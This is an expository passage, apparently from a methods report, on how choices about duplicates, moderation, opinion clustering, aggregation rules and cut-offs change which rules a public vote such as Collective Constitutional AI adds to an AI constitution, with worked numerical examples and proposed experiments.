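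Organisers must also decide what score a merged rule gets. If two versions of a rule score 0.75 and 0.65, the merged rule clears a cut-off of 0.723 on its highest score but not on its average of 0.70. An analyst can easily run both. Removing duplicates during moderation, before anyone votes on them, makes it harder to compare ways of merging them and can hide how many people proposed the same idea, unless the organisers keep a count.

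Duplicates also matter in processes based on comparing answers. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, studied the standard way of training a reward model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and then scores new ones. This method ranks each answer by its average win rate against all the others, so adding a copy of one answer changes the set that every answer is compared against.

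Adding a duplicate answer can change which answer has the highest average win rate, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose answer A beats B in 60% of comparisons and C in 45%, while B beats C in 70%. B has the higher average win rate, 55% against 52.5% for A. If an exact copy of B is added and ties with the original, A's average rises to 55% and B's falls to 53.3%. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) adds that duplicates can change how likely the trained model is to give any answer from the duplicated cluster.

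Procaccia and colleagues propose giving less weight to answers that closely resemble others. They prove that adding a small number of near-duplicates then has only a limited effect on the scores. In their small test, which used answers to a single prompt and language models as judges, duplicates affected the standard method much more than the weighted one. An organiser could apply this to a list of rules by counting each of three versions of one rule as a third of a rule.

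### Testing a different option set on stored votes

The effect of deleting a statement depends on the aggregation rule. If the organisers accept every statement above a fixed level of overall agreement, deleting one has no effect on the others. If they accept a fixed number of statements, deleting an accepted one adds the statement ranked next. Under group-aware consensus, every score may change, because the opinion groups depend on all the votes. Repeating the analysis many times, each time leaving out a random tenth of the statements, would show how sensitive the final list is to deletions.

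An analyst can test looser moderation by restoring rejected statements that were visible for a while. Polis ignores votes on rejected statements when it forms the opinion groups but keeps them in the exported data. Gelauff found 180,944 such votes, 89% of them from people other than the statement's author. These votes come only from people who took part before the statement was removed, who may differ from those who came later.

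Analysts can also choose whether to count authors' votes on their own statements. Polis automatically records authors as agreeing with what they submit. Gelauff used authors' other votes to predict their real opinions on 6,980 statements, all those for which this was possible, and predicted that the author would have disagreed with 18.5% of them. Some people may submit a statement to see how others react. The automatic vote hardly matters among 200 others, but it is a tenth of the evidence for a statement with ten votes. Analysts can easily drop these votes and run the analysis again.

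An analyst could have a language model predict how participants would have voted on statements they never saw. Small and colleagues include this in their list of possible uses of language models in Polis, but they place it last in an order from low-risk to speculative. The analyst could test the predictions against votes that people did cast, though accuracy on those votes would not guarantee accuracy on the unusual statements that moderators tend to reject.

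### An experiment with random assignment

No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned participants to different seed lists in a process like this. A small experiment could test whether participants imitate the seed statements, separately from any influence they have on each other. Organisers would recruit 600 people, show each person one of three seed lists, chosen at random, and ask them to write a few rules for a chatbot without seeing other participants' rules. If the three groups wrote about different subjects, the seeds would be the likely cause.

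One list should contain only examples from an unrelated topic, such as rules for a public library, to show participants the format without suggesting what an AI system should do. Of the other two lists, one could come from the developer's existing document and one from the developer's critics.

A larger experiment would be needed to test whether these differences persist after voting and moderation. Combining the three seed lists with a strict and a lenient moderation policy gives six conditions. With four conversations per condition and 300 people per conversation, the organisers would need 7,200 participants. They should assign people to conversations at random and keep the recruitment, instructions and number of seeds the same throughout. Showing statements evenly would stop the priority formula from adding further differences.

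The four conversations per condition are essential because participants in the same conversation influence one another, so even two conversations with identical seeds will produce somewhat different lists. The organisers need to measure that variation before they can judge the effect of the seeds and moderation. Suppose that lists from the same condition share 60% of their ideas on average. The seeds and moderation matter little if lists from different conditions share 57%, but a great deal if they share only 30%.

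The lists can be compared by having people who don't know which condition each statement came from group all the statements by idea. A new sample of participants could then vote on one statement for each idea. This would distinguish ideas that lost a vote from ideas that nobody raised. If an idea is missing from every conversation that started with the developer's seeds but gets 85% support in the new sample, the seed list probably kept participants from raising it.

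Organisers could also test the effect of moderation within an ordinary public vote at almost no extra cost. When a moderator wants to reject a statement as vague or irrelevant, the software could still show it to a random tenth of participants. With 1,000 participants, each statement would collect up to 100 votes, enough for a rough estimate of its support. Organisers should exclude hateful or dangerous statements from the test and tell participants about it in advance.

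## How far does the result depend on how participants are grouped?

A statement's group-aware consensus score depends on which participants are in each opinion group. Polis forms these groups from the same votes it uses to calculate the score, and an analyst can regroup the participants using the stored votes.

### Five steps from votes to groups

Before grouping participants, Polis leaves out people with fewer than seven votes, unless they voted on every statement available to them or the conversation is very small. This rule can exclude many people. In the conversations that Gelauff collected, at least a quarter of participants cast six votes or fewer on their first visit, and fewer than one in ten came back. Excluded people's votes count towards a statement's overall agreement but not towards its group-aware consensus, because they belong to no group. An analyst could change the minimum,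 or form the groups without these people and then add each one to the nearest group.

Next, Polis fills each gap in the table with the average vote on that statement. Grossi notes that this may seem crude and objects that it attributes attitudes to people who never expressed them. Predicting each missing vote more carefully, as the deliberation platform Remesh does, would be less crude but would still attribute unexpressed attitudes to people. That objection is weaker here because the filled-in votes affect only who belongs to which group and do not count as agreement in the score. But they make up most of the data used to form the groups. In Collective Constitutional AI, about 86% of the table was empty.

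The third step, principal component analysis, turns the table into the two-dimensional map that keeps participants as close as possible to their original positions, measured by squared distance. Grossi points out that this method wasn't designed for yes-or-no data, and he questions whether minimising that distance has any democratic justification. He would like methods that discard information to also guarantee participants some fairness. If participants divide over political neutrality, safety and humor, and the three divisions are unrelated, a two-dimensional map can't show them all. A simple alternative is to group people on five or ten dimensions and use the two-dimensional map only for display.

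Polis then divides the map with k-means clustering, which looks for groups that minimise the total squared distance between participants and the centre of their group. The Computational Democracy Project describes k-means as old, simple and limited in the patterns it can find, but also predictable and easy to interpret. Grossi objects that it may leave some people far from the centre of their own group. He suggests "fair clustering" methods, some of which are designed to represent every sizeable set of participants.

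Group-aware consensus protects a small group only if the software identifies it as a group, as an invented example shows. Suppose 950 participants are spread evenly along a line from −1 to 1, and a close-knit minority of 50 sits at 2.5. If the 50 form their own group, the total squared distance between participants and their group's center is 317. Cutting the line at about 0.23 instead, and grouping the 50 with the 368 people to the right of the cut, lowers the total to 248. The best solution with two groups therefore splits the majority and absorbs the minority. Suppose also that 92% of the majority and none of the 50 agree with a rule. The rule scores about 0.02 if the minority has its own group and about 0.74 if it doesn't.

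The last step is to choose the number of groups. Polis tries several numbers and compares them by the silhouette coefficient, which is high when people are much closer to their own group than to the next one. It also smooths the choice over time so that the reported number doesn't jump back and forth. The coefficient needs at least two groups, and Polis always selects between two and five. It therefore can't report that the participants form a single group, and k-means can split them into two even when their votes show no real clusters. If the shuffling test described earlier shows that the real groups are no better separated than groups formed from shuffled votes, treating everyone as one group is at least as defensible as dividing them.

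### Reported and recomputed groups

Polis updates its groups while people are still voting. Each update starts from the map, group centres and number of groups produced by the previous one. Polis could therefore report different groups for two conversations that end with the same votes, if the votes arrived in a different order or a moderator rejected a statement earlier in one than in the other.

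Gelauff tested this by regrouping the final votes of 112 conversations with the same settings but without the inherited starting point. The number of groups matched the reported number in 70 conversations, was higher in 33, and was lower in nine.

| Number of groups | Reported (114 conversations) | Recomputed (112 conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85 | 70 |
| 3 | 20 | 15 |
| 4 | 6 | 15 |
| 5 | 3 | 12 |

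Gelauff cautions that the recomputed numbers are different but not more correct, and that choosing the better number for a conversation would require a closer look at that conversation. The comparison also covers only the number of groups. Two runs can both produce three groups but put different people in them, so the 70 matches don't show that the groups stayed the same.

Random starting points explain very little of this. Six independent starts gave identical groupings in 97.8% of cases. But those runs all used the final votes. The reported groups also depend on every earlier update, and the exported files contain only the last one. Gelauff could not meaningfully recover the reported groups from the exports, and he also found several bugs in the code.

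An analyst should therefore expect trouble reproducing a published grouping. The exported files usually record each participant's group, so one specification can use those assignments and others can regroup participants using the final votes. Gelauff recommends that organisers do their own grouping after voting closes, once they have cleaned the data and decided what they want to learn from it.

### Why more groups lower the score

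Group-aware consensus multiplies one number per group, and none of these numbers can exceed 1. Suppose that 86% of every group agrees with a statement. Leaving out the added 1 and 2, its score falls as the number of groups rises:

| Number of groups | Score if 86% of each group agrees | Agreement needed in every group to score 0.723 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.740 | 85.0% |
| 3 | 0.636 | 89.8% |
| 4 | 0.547 | 92.2% |
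| 5 | 0.470 | 93.7% |

Collective Constitutional AI had two groups and an effective cut-off of 0.723. An organiser who reused that cut-off would accept the statement with two groups and reject it with three or more, although the same people cast the same votes. Splitting a group can never raise the product, because at least one of the two parts has an agreement share no higher than the whole group's, and multiplying by the other part's share cannot raise the result.

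The boundary between groups affects the result even if the number of groups stays at two. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which 60 of 100 people approve of a statement. If the groups have 70 and 30 members and each contains 30 of the supporters, the product of the two approval rates is 3/7 × 1, or 0.43. If 20 opponents move from the larger group to the smaller one and no votes change, both groups have 50 members and the product falls to 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36.

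### Scores that don't penalise extra groups

The geometric mean removes the automatic penalty. It takes the square root of the product for two groups, the cube root for three, and so on:

$$\mathrm{GM}(s)=\left(\prod_{g\in G}P(\text{agree}\mid g,s)\right)^{1/|G|}$$

With the geometric mean, a statement that 86% of every group supports scores 0.86 however many groups there are. For two groups, a cut-off of 0.723 on the product corresponds to its square root, about 0.850, on the geometric mean. Within a single grouping, both measures rank statements in the same order, so switching to the geometric mean makes a difference only if the organiser applies the same cut-off to different numbers of groups.

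This version counts every group equally. Blair and colleagues discuss a family of scores that includes a geometric mean weighted by group size, in which a group with 30% of the participants has an exponent of 0.3. The family also includes the minimum, which is the share who agree in the least favorable group. Remesh uses the minimum.

Suppose 90% of a group of 700 participants and 60% of a group of 300 agree with a statement. The software then splits the larger group into two groups of 350, and 90% of each agree.

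| Score | Two groups | Three groups |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Geometric mean, groups count equally | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Geometric mean, weighted by size | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Minimum | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Splitting the majority into two groups can raise the equal-weight geometric mean, because the majority then counts as two groups out of three. Weighting groups by size fixes this flaw but weakens the protection for small groups. If 96% of a group of 950 and only 10% of a group of 50 agree, the weighted mean is 0.86, which passes a cut-off of 0.850, while the equal-weight mean is 0.31.

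The minimum protects small groups most strongly, since any group can block a statement regardless of its size. It is also the most sensitive to sparse votes. In a group of 30 people who each vote on 14% of the statements, a typical statement gets about four votes. Even if all four are in favor, the smoothed estimate is 5/6, or 0.83, so almost no statement could pass a cut-off of 0.850. Splitting the least favorable group also lowers the minimum, unless its parts support the statement equally.

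The product and the minimum also correspond to different definitions of broad support. Suppose again that 60 people approve and the groups have 70 and 30 members. The minimum is highest when 60% of each group approves. The product is highest when 30 supporters come from each group (43% of the larger group and all of the smaller one). Blair and colleagues describe the first idea as proportionality and the second as connectivity, because having equal numbers of supporters in each group creates the most pairs of supporters from different groups. Under the product, one person in a small group has more influence than one in a large group. Collective Constitutional AI reports groups of 708 and 386 people. If agreement and turnout on a statement were similar in both, a changed vote in the smaller group would move the score nearly twice as much as one in the larger group.

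Organisers can also keep the product but select a fixed number of statements instead of all those above a fixed score. Extra groups then lower every score, but the list stays the same length and changes only if the ranking changes. The product still gives small groups extra influence, but the list fills up even when few statements have broad support. A reanalysis of Collective Constitutional AI should probably take this approach, because Huang and colleagues fixed the number of ideas, and 0.723 was the score at which they reached it. With three groups, their effective cut-off would have been lower.

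### Groups formed by each statement

All these scores still rely on a single division of the participants. Blair and colleagues object that one division can miss important disagreements, and propose using many. To score a statement *x*, they take another statement *y* and divide the participants into those who approve of *y* and those who don't. They measure the support for *x* in each group, repeat this for every statement *y*, and average the results. This method doesn't require a map or a choice of how many groups to use.

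Blair and colleagues compared the approaches on surveys from French presidential elections, in which voters marked every candidate they approved of. In the 2007 data, 47% of 2,836 voters approved of François Bayrou, a centrist. Both of the new scores ranked him first of 12 candidates, while group-aware consensus ranked him 11th. One of the new scores uses the minimum instead of multiplying, so the formula could explain part of the difference. But the other, pairwise disagreement, multiplies the support on the two sides, as group-aware consensus does across groups, and adjusts for their sizes. The grouping is therefore a more likely explanation than the multiplication. Blair and colleagues also attribute the low rank to the particular groups that the clustering produced.

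They then hid some of the votes and checked how closely each method's ranking matched the one it produced with all the votes. Group-aware consensus became noticeably less reliable when fewer than half of the votes remained. When they hid votes in the pattern that Polis's display order would produce, the group-aware rankings at low response rates tended to be negatively correlated with the full-data ranking. The rankings from the new scores stayed close to their full-data versions.

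This is a warning for processes with sparse votes, but the test was harsher than a typical Polis conversation. With 12 candidates and 15% of the votes, each voter has fewer than two votes on average, whereas participants in Collective Constitutional AI cast about 38. If Blair and colleagues applied their seven-vote minimum to such sparse data, hardly anyone would have remained to be grouped. They also grouped the final data once instead of updating the groups during the vote, so the experiment does not test the effect of inherited starting points.

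In a real Polis conversation about Seattle's $15 minimum wage, with 339 voters and 54 statements, the methods ranked different statements first. The top statement under group-aware consensus warned that customers would have to pay more, and 59% approved of it. Under the new score based on the minimum, the top statement was that businesses shouldn't pay less than a livable wage, and 63% approved of it. The complete votes are unknown, so this case can't show which method came closer to the result they would give.

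Using every statement to divide participants makes the result depend more on the option set. If participants submit ten statements about political bias and one about privacy, the division over political bias counts ten times. Blair and colleagues assume that contentious issues attract more statements and that moderators remove irrelevant ones. They suggest giving platitudes and off-topic statements less weight, but a person or a language model would have to identify them. Sparse votes are also a problem. In Collective Constitutional AI, about 19 people would have voted on both statements in a typical pair. If 85% of them agreed with *y*, only about three would be on the other side. Averaging over 274 such divisions reduces some of the error, but the minimum of two noisy shares still tends to be too low.

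### Grouping by demographics or declared politics

Organisers can define opinion groups themselves instead of using an algorithm. The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Group* says they could do this using people's responses to a few hand-picked statements. Polis also supports "meta-statements", such as "I currently own a cat", which describe the participant and aren't used in the clustering. A process about AI could ask people whether they use chatbots at work or which party they support, then calculate agreement within each group. Organisers who use Remesh typically specify the groups in advance, such as Israelis and Palestinians in a peacebuilding project.

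Organisers can announce fixed groups before the vote, and neither the order of the votes nor a change in the software will alter them. Fixed groups also avoid a circularity in the Polis method, where a divisive statement helps to define the groups that then give it a low score. An analyst who wants to keep opinion groups can reduce this problem by forming them without the statement being scored.

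People who share a demographic category may not share an opinion. *Opinion Change or Differential Turnout* (Gelauff and Goel, 2024) examines changes that residents of Austin, Texas, proposed to the city's budget in 2020. After the murder of George Floyd, responses surged and overwhelmingly favored cutting police funding. The issue was closely tied to racial justice, yet White respondents supported cuts notably more often than Black respondents did. An organiser who used race to predict opinion could easily have guessed wrong about which group was more supportive. Clustering people by the budgets they proposed gave a more detailed picture of those who wanted cuts. The participants were self-selected, so the figures don't describe the whole city. Gelauff and Goel leave open whether an advisory process should reweight responses by demographics or use clusters to protect people with minority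 opinions.

Agreement across age groups or regions shows that a principle doesn't leave out a recognisable part of the population, while agreement across opinion groups shows that people who disagree about other rules accept this one. Agreement across opinion groups is usually a harder test because the software chose those groups for their differences. If opinions hardly vary by region, each regional group will resemble the public as a whole, so requiring agreement across regions won't protect a minority spread evenly across the country.

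Combining even a few characteristics produces too many groups. Two genders, three age bands and four regions make 24 groups, or about 42 people each in a sample of 1,002. With 14% of possible votes cast, each statement would get about six votes from each group. Multiplying agreement rates across the 24 groups would give only 0.03 for a statement that 86% of every group supports. Running each characteristic as a separate specification is more practical.

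Huang and colleagues chose not to use demographic information in their analysis because of privacy and because they did not want to appear to speak for particular groups. They acknowledged that a demographic breakdown could be very useful for checking whether marginalised people are adequately represented. Organisers who want one should ask participants for permission before the vote and combine any categories small enough to identify someone.

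### Regrouping the Collective Constitutional AI votes

No published reanalysis of the released Collective Constitutional AI votes seems to have tested other groupings. It would be worth starting with the possibility that the participants did not form two camps at all. Huang and colleagues calculated a polarization index for each statement:

$$\mathrm{PI}=1-\left|\frac{\text{agree votes}-\text{disagree votes}}{\text{all votes}}\right|$$

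The index is 0 when everyone votes the same way and 1 when the two sides are equal. The median was 0.25, so on a typical statement the larger side led by 75 percentage points. The team concluded that participants mostly agreed about how chatbots should behave. This result could come from two real groups that differ on a minority of statements, or from a single group that the software split because it had to return at least two. Repeating the grouping on shuffled votes would help show which explanation is right.

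An analyst could then select 95 ideas under each of seven groupings: the published groups; a single group; two, three, four and five groups newly formed from the final votes; and the divisions created by each statement. The first six could all use the product, so that only the grouping changes. The seventh needs a rule for combining many divisions, so the analyst should report it separately or run it with several rules. Statements supported by nearly everyone should be selected under all seven. The analyst should look most closely at statements just above the cut-off that have much more support in one published group than in the other, since their scores depend most on where the boundary between groups is drawn.

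## How far does the result depend on the aggregation rule and the cut-off?

Once organisers have chosen a grouping, or decided not to use one, they still have to choose a rule for building the list and decide where to end it. Halpern and colleagues observe that selecting statements from agree votes is the same problem as electing a committee when voters may approve as many candidates as they like. Social choice theorists, who study collective decisions mathematically, have devised many rules for such elections. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) compares several of them on votes from real online discussions.

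### Five rules on the same votes

Suppose 12 people vote on eight proposed rules for a chatbot, and the organisers want to adopt three. Eight people support the Blue party and four the Green party. Four of the 12 are teachers, two from each party, and they approve only of the two rules about schoolwork.

| The chatbot should… | Blue, not teachers (6) | Green, not teachers (2) | Teachers (4) | Total approvals | Approval in the less favorable party |
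|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. say when it is unsure | 6 | 2 | 0 | 8 | 50% |
| B. never give medical advice | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0% |
| C. send medical questions to a doctor | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0% |
| D. cite its sources | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 38% |
| E. keep its answers short | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 38% |
| F. refuse to write school essays | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 25% |
| G. give students only hints | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 25% |
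| H. address users formally | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Three of the six Blue supporters in the first column approve D, and the other three approve E.

The simplest rule is to choose the statements with the most approvals, which are A, B and C. Halpern and colleagues say that Polis's main method for listing widely supported statements is essentially the same, except that it counts only the people who saw each statement. Two of the three chosen statements express much the same idea about medicine, and none represents the teachers.

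A bridging rule selects statements that opposing groups both accept. The common version is the minimum score from the previous section, which ranks statements by their approval in the least favorable group. With the two parties as groups, the rule selects A, D and E, as would group-aware consensus. The teachers, who are split evenly between the parties, again get nothing.

Organisers may instead want the list to cover the range of views. One way is to measure the distance between two statements as the share of people who voted differently on them. The coverage gap of a list *S* is then the distance from the worst-covered statement *o* outside the list to its nearest neighbour on it:

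$$\mathrm{CG}(S)=\max_{o\notin S}\;\min_{s\in S}\,d(o,s)$$

The list with the smallest gap is A, F and H. G could replace F, since the same people approve both. Nobody approves H, but including it reduces the largest gap to 0.25. Without H on the list, H's nearest neighbour would be F or G, which differ from it on four of the 12 votes, a gap of 0.33. A rule that covers opinions can therefore give a place on the list to one that hardly anyone holds.

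Justified representation requires the list to represent groups of people instead of opinions. If *n* people vote and the list has *k* places, every group of at least *n*/*k* people who all approve some statement in common must include someone who approves a statement on the list. In the example, 12/3 = 4, so the condition covers the four teachers. Both A, B, C and A, D, E fail because no teacher approves anything on either list. The usual procedure repeatedly adds the statement with the most approvals among people who don't yet approve anything on the list, as long as at least *n*/*k* of them approve it. It picks A, which eight people approve, then F or G, which the four teachers approve. Everyone then approves something on the list, so any statement can take the last place.

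If F and G both make the list, the teachers are a third of the voters and have two thirds of the places. Balanced justified representation, which *Generative Social Choice* (2023) introduced, rules this out. It requires a way to divide the voters evenly among the selected statements, here four people to each. No group of *n*/*k* people who approve a common statement may all end up assigned to statements they don't approve. The list A, F, G fails because only four of the eight non-teachers can go to A. The other four also approve A but are left with statements about schoolwork. Replacing G with B, C, D or E solves the problem. (The formal definition that Hafid and colleagues print is stricter and would reject a list that their own worked example accepts, so anyone reusing the method should check which version the code applies.)

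| Rule | Selected statements | People who approve at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Most approvals | A, B, C | 8 |
| Bridging between parties | A, D, E | 8 |
| Smallest coverage gap | A, F, H | 12 |
| Justified representation | A, F and any other | 12 |
| Balanced justified representation | A, F and one of B, C, D, E | 12 |

The last two rows show the results of the usual procedures. Several lists can meet each condition, so an analyst also needs a way to choose among them, such as total approvals. By that measure, the balanced list would be A, F and either B or C.

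Plain justified representation is a weak test. Hafid and colleagues report that in the experiments in *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025), one or two comments were typically enough to satisfy it on a list of eight, leaving about three quarters of the list unconstrained. The test also requires only one person in each large group to be represented. *Combining Voting and Abstract Argumentation to Understand Online Discussions* (2024) considers a stronger version that requires every member of the group to be represented, in a slightly different setting where the organisers select whole points of view instead of single statements. The paper proves that in some cases no selection of the required size satisfies the stronger version.

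Missing votes make these tests harder to apply. *Approval-Based Committee Voting under Incomplete Information* (2021) distinguishes lists that satisfy justified representation under at least one way of filling in the missing votes from lists that satisfy it under every way. Suppose one of the teachers never saw F or G. If that teacher would have approved F, the list A, B, C still fails. If the teacher would have rejected both, only three people share a statement, which is too few to entitle them to a place on the list, so A, B, C passes. An analyst can report both cases instead of relying on one method of guessing the missing votes.

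### Six questions about protest

Hafid and colleagues ran their comparison on discussions from Remesh, where participants write an opinion in their own words and vote on a few opinions written by others. The discussions used representative samples of the US public and covered six questions, such as what makes a protest appropriate. Each question had between 105 and 307 participants and about as many opinions. Participants also described their politics, from very liberal to very conservative, and the researchers used these answers to define the groups for bridging.

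Most of the votes in the analysis are predictions. Remesh estimates how likely each person is to approve each opinion they didn't vote on, and Hafid and colleagues turned these estimates into approvals or disapprovals with a threshold of 0.5. This can misstate how well a list represents people. Suppose a participant has a 40% chance of approving each of five selected opinions. The threshold turns all five into disapprovals, so the participant counts as unrepresented. If the approvals were independent, the participant's chance of approving at least one would be 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. To see how much the lists change, an analyst could move the threshold or repeatedly draw votes at random from the estimated probabilities.

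The researchers tested the five kinds of rule described above and their own new rule, DiverseBJR, which adds a preference for dissimilar opinions to balanced justified representation. They judged every list by five measures. The first is the share of all participants who approve nothing on the list, and the second is the median of that share across the political groups. The third, the consensus measure, is whether the list contains at least one opinion that every political group supports. The other two are the coverage gap and the amount of repetition within the list.

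They called a question controversial if five opinions chosen at random left more than 20% of participants unrepresented, and consensual if they left fewer than 5%. Two questions were controversial and four were consensual. No rule came first on every measure. On the controversial questions, the pattern was roughly this:

| Rule | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Most approvals | Consensus about level with the representation rules | Represented people no better than random selection; largest coverage gap at most lengths |
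| Bridging | Highest consensus | Usually left more people unrepresented than the representation rules |
| Smallest coverage gap | Best coverage, least repetition | No guarantee for large groups, though it sometimes represented more people on medium-length lists |
| Plain and balanced justified representation | Few people unrepresented on short lists | Less consensus than bridging |
| DiverseBJR | Usually the fewest people unrepresented on lists of two or three; little repetition | Less consensus than bridging |

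No rule won overall, partly because Hafid and colleagues chose a rule to match each measure. Bridging was therefore bound to do best on consensus, and the coverage rule on coverage. How each rule did on the other measures is more useful. Picking the most popular opinions did surprisingly little to represent people, because the same people tended to approve all of them. The representation rules reached about the same level of consensus as simple popularity, so in these data organisers would have lost little consensus by protecting large minorities.

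DiverseBJR's results depend on how similar two opinions must be to count as neighbours. The researchers set a very loose threshold of 0.8, so two opinions are neighbours even if 80% of participants voted differently on them. They also tried other values, and the new rule improved on the balanced rule at every one.

On the consensual questions, every rule left fewer people unrepresented, and bridging and the coverage rule improved the most. When people approve most of what they read, almost any list contains something for everyone. The balanced rules also covered the range of opinions less well than bridging did on longer lists. Collective Constitutional AI looks more like these questions than the controversial ones. Its median statement scored 0.70, about the score a statement gets when 84% of each group agrees with it. With agreement that high, almost everyone would support at least one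 of a handful of statements chosen at random. The choice of rule could still change which principles make the list, but it would probably have little effect on how many people approve at least one of them.

To check whether their results were due to the predicted votes, Hafid and colleagues repeated the analysis on data that Tessler and colleagues (2024) collected from a virtual citizens' assembly in the UK. Participants in groups of five each wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age, then rated the others' opinions on a seven-point scale. This gave 174 small tables with no missing votes. Only ratings of "somewhat agree" or stronger counted as approval, so neutral ratings did not.

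The representation rules again left fewer people unrepresented than the most-approvals rule, except on lists of one opinion. That exception, which Hafid and colleagues call unexpected, follows from arithmetic, because the most approved opinion is the single choice that leaves the fewest people unrepresented. The check is limited because, as the researchers admit, nobody needs an algorithm to summarise five opinions. The public data also don't record political leanings, so the researchers couldn't test bridging or consensus. The evidence on bridging therefore comes from six questions about one subject.

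### Do people notice the difference?

A list can score well on a mathematical measure of representation without making people feel represented. *The Efficacy of Different Analysis Algorithms for Summarizing Online Deliberations* (Venkat, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which a nationally representative sample judged how well three kinds of summary represented their concerns. One was the summary that Polis produces from its opinion groups. The two newer kinds were one that used an algorithm from social choice theory, meant to portray all perspectives, and one that drew on abstract argumentation, a formal theory of which claims conflict, and was meant to keep the comments within each perspective consistent. The social-choice version consistently did better than the Polis version.

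This is the most direct evidence that participants care which rule the organisers use. Venkat adds that the social-choice method needs more theoretical work before organisers can fully adopt it. A summary also differs from a constitution. A policymaker who reads a summary can weigh its comments against each other, so people may be content to find their own view among them. The rules in a constitution all apply to the same chatbot, so a participant may feel well represented by one rule but object to three others.

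*Generative Social Choice* reports that 84 of 100 US residents felt very well represented under a process that uses balanced representation. A language model wrote a short list of statements from people's free-form opinions on abortion policy, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of the aggregation rule.

An earlier experiment found no benefit from changing the rule. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), Bakker and colleagues asked groups of four or five people in the UK to write their opinions on a political question. A language model drafted 16 possible consensus statements, and a second model predicted how much each person would agree with each draft. The software picked the draft with the best combined prediction. The researchers tried combining the predictions by taking the average (utilitarian), the lowest (egalitarian)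 and the product (Bernoulli–Nash). The product works like group-aware consensus with every person as a separate group.

If the choice of rule had mattered, the utilitarian draft should have had the highest average agreement, the egalitarian draft the highest minimum agreement, and so on. None showed the expected advantage. In the only comparison that differed clearly from chance, the utilitarian draft had higher minimum agreement than the egalitarian one. Bakker and colleagues suggest that drafts with high average agreement also tended to please the least satisfied person, so the three rules favored similar drafts. Errors in the predicted agreement could have had the same effect.

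In this experiment, unlike the others, all 16 drafts came from a model trained to write statements that the whole group could accept. In a public vote, people submit rules for AI behavior that suit some participants and annoy others, so the result depends more on the aggregation rule. If organisers let a language model rewrite submissions into agreeable compromises before the vote, a multiverse analysis may find that the aggregation rule hardly matters, and the choice to examine would then be the rewriting.

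### Where the list ends

A fixed score is the easiest cut-off to explain, but the same score can be stricter under one rule than another. In the invented table, accepting every statement that at least half the voters approve gives A, B and C, while requiring approval from at least half of each party leaves only A. An analyst who changes the rule but keeps the score will mostly measure the change in the number of statements accepted.

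If the organisers fix the number of statements, different rules produce lists of the same length, which are easier to compare, but near-duplicates such as B and C can take two places. Huang and colleagues avoided this by fixing the number of ideas instead. If the organisers want three ideas and count B and C as one, D and E tie for third place, so the organisers also need a tie-breaking rule.

Under the representation rules, the length of the list also determines which minorities can claim a place. A group needs four people to claim one of three places but six to claim one of two, so the teachers lose their claim when the list is shortened, although nobody has changed a vote. Among the 1,002 participants in Collective Constitutional AI, any 34 people who agree on something would have a claim to a place on a list of 30 statements, and any 11 would have one on a list of 95.

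A long list will also almost always satisfy plain justified representation. If the list has 95 places, a typical participant in Collective Constitutional AI would have voted on about 13 of the selected statements and almost certainly agreed with at least one. The balanced version or another stronger condition would be a more informative test of a long constitution.

Extending a list can also remove statements from it. Suppose 60 of 100 people approve statement X, 50 approve Y, and the other 50 approve Z. Organisers who want as many people as possible to approve at least one listed statement would choose X for a list of one, but Y and Z for a list of two, because together those cover all 100 people. Hafid and colleagues point out that their balanced rules can do this, because the list is built afresh for each length. Organisers who use such a rule can't publish a top ten and later extend it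 to a top twenty without checking whether the first ten still belong. Rankings by approvals or by bridging score don't have this problem.

Another option is to limit the total number of words. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) gives each participant an equal share of the word limit, and a statement needs enough supporters for their combined shares to cover its length. With 1,000 participants and a 500-word limit, each share is half a word, so a ten-word rule needs 20 supporters and a 40-word rule with an explanation needs 80. This could suit a developer who wants reasons along with the rules, although it favors short statements over careful ones.

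Organisers can also weight statements by score instead of using a cut-off, as Huang and colleagues mention. The model could, for example, apply higher-scoring statements more often during training. Statements that score 0.73 and 0.71 would then have nearly the same influence, whereas a cut-off of 0.723 keeps the first and discards the second. But the organisers would have to choose a formula for the weights. Suppose half the statements average 0.82 and the other half 0.50. The lower half gets 38% of the total weight if the weight equals the score, but 27% if it equals the square of the score. Contradictory statements would also both stay in the constitution, and the model would have to follow one in some comparisons and the other in the rest.

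### Scores near the line

How much a cut-off matters depends on how many statements score close to it. Imagine two processes that each accept statements scoring at least 0.72:

| Process | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.93, 0.91, 0.88, 0.86, 0.84 | 0.55, 0.52, 0.47, 0.40, 0.33 |
| Second | 0.93, 0.88, 0.80, 0.74, 0.73 | 0.71, 0.70, 0.60, 0.50, 0.33 |

Suppose a different but equally defensible way of filling in missing votes moves each score by up to 0.03. The first list can't change, but in the second process four of the ten statements could cross the cut-off. This is because public support in the second process is bunched around the organisers' cut-off, not because the method is less reliable there. Fixing the list at five statements wouldn't help much, because the fourth to seventh scores are so close that small changes can reorder them.

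Collective Constitutional AI may resemble the second process, because its cut-off was close to the median score. Each score also rested on a limited number of votes. If the votes were spread evenly, a typical statement received about 139, with roughly 90 from the larger group and 49 from the smaller. For a statement that 85% of each group supports, random variation in who voted would give the score a standard error of about 0.05. A statement whose true score was 0.02 above the cut-off would then fall below it in roughly a third of samples, even with the same analytic choices.

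A nearby gap in the scores would have given Huang and colleagues a more stable cut-off. An analyst could sort the statements by score and look for the widest gap within, say, ten places of the planned cut-off. The organisers should choose this procedure before they see which statements it would keep.

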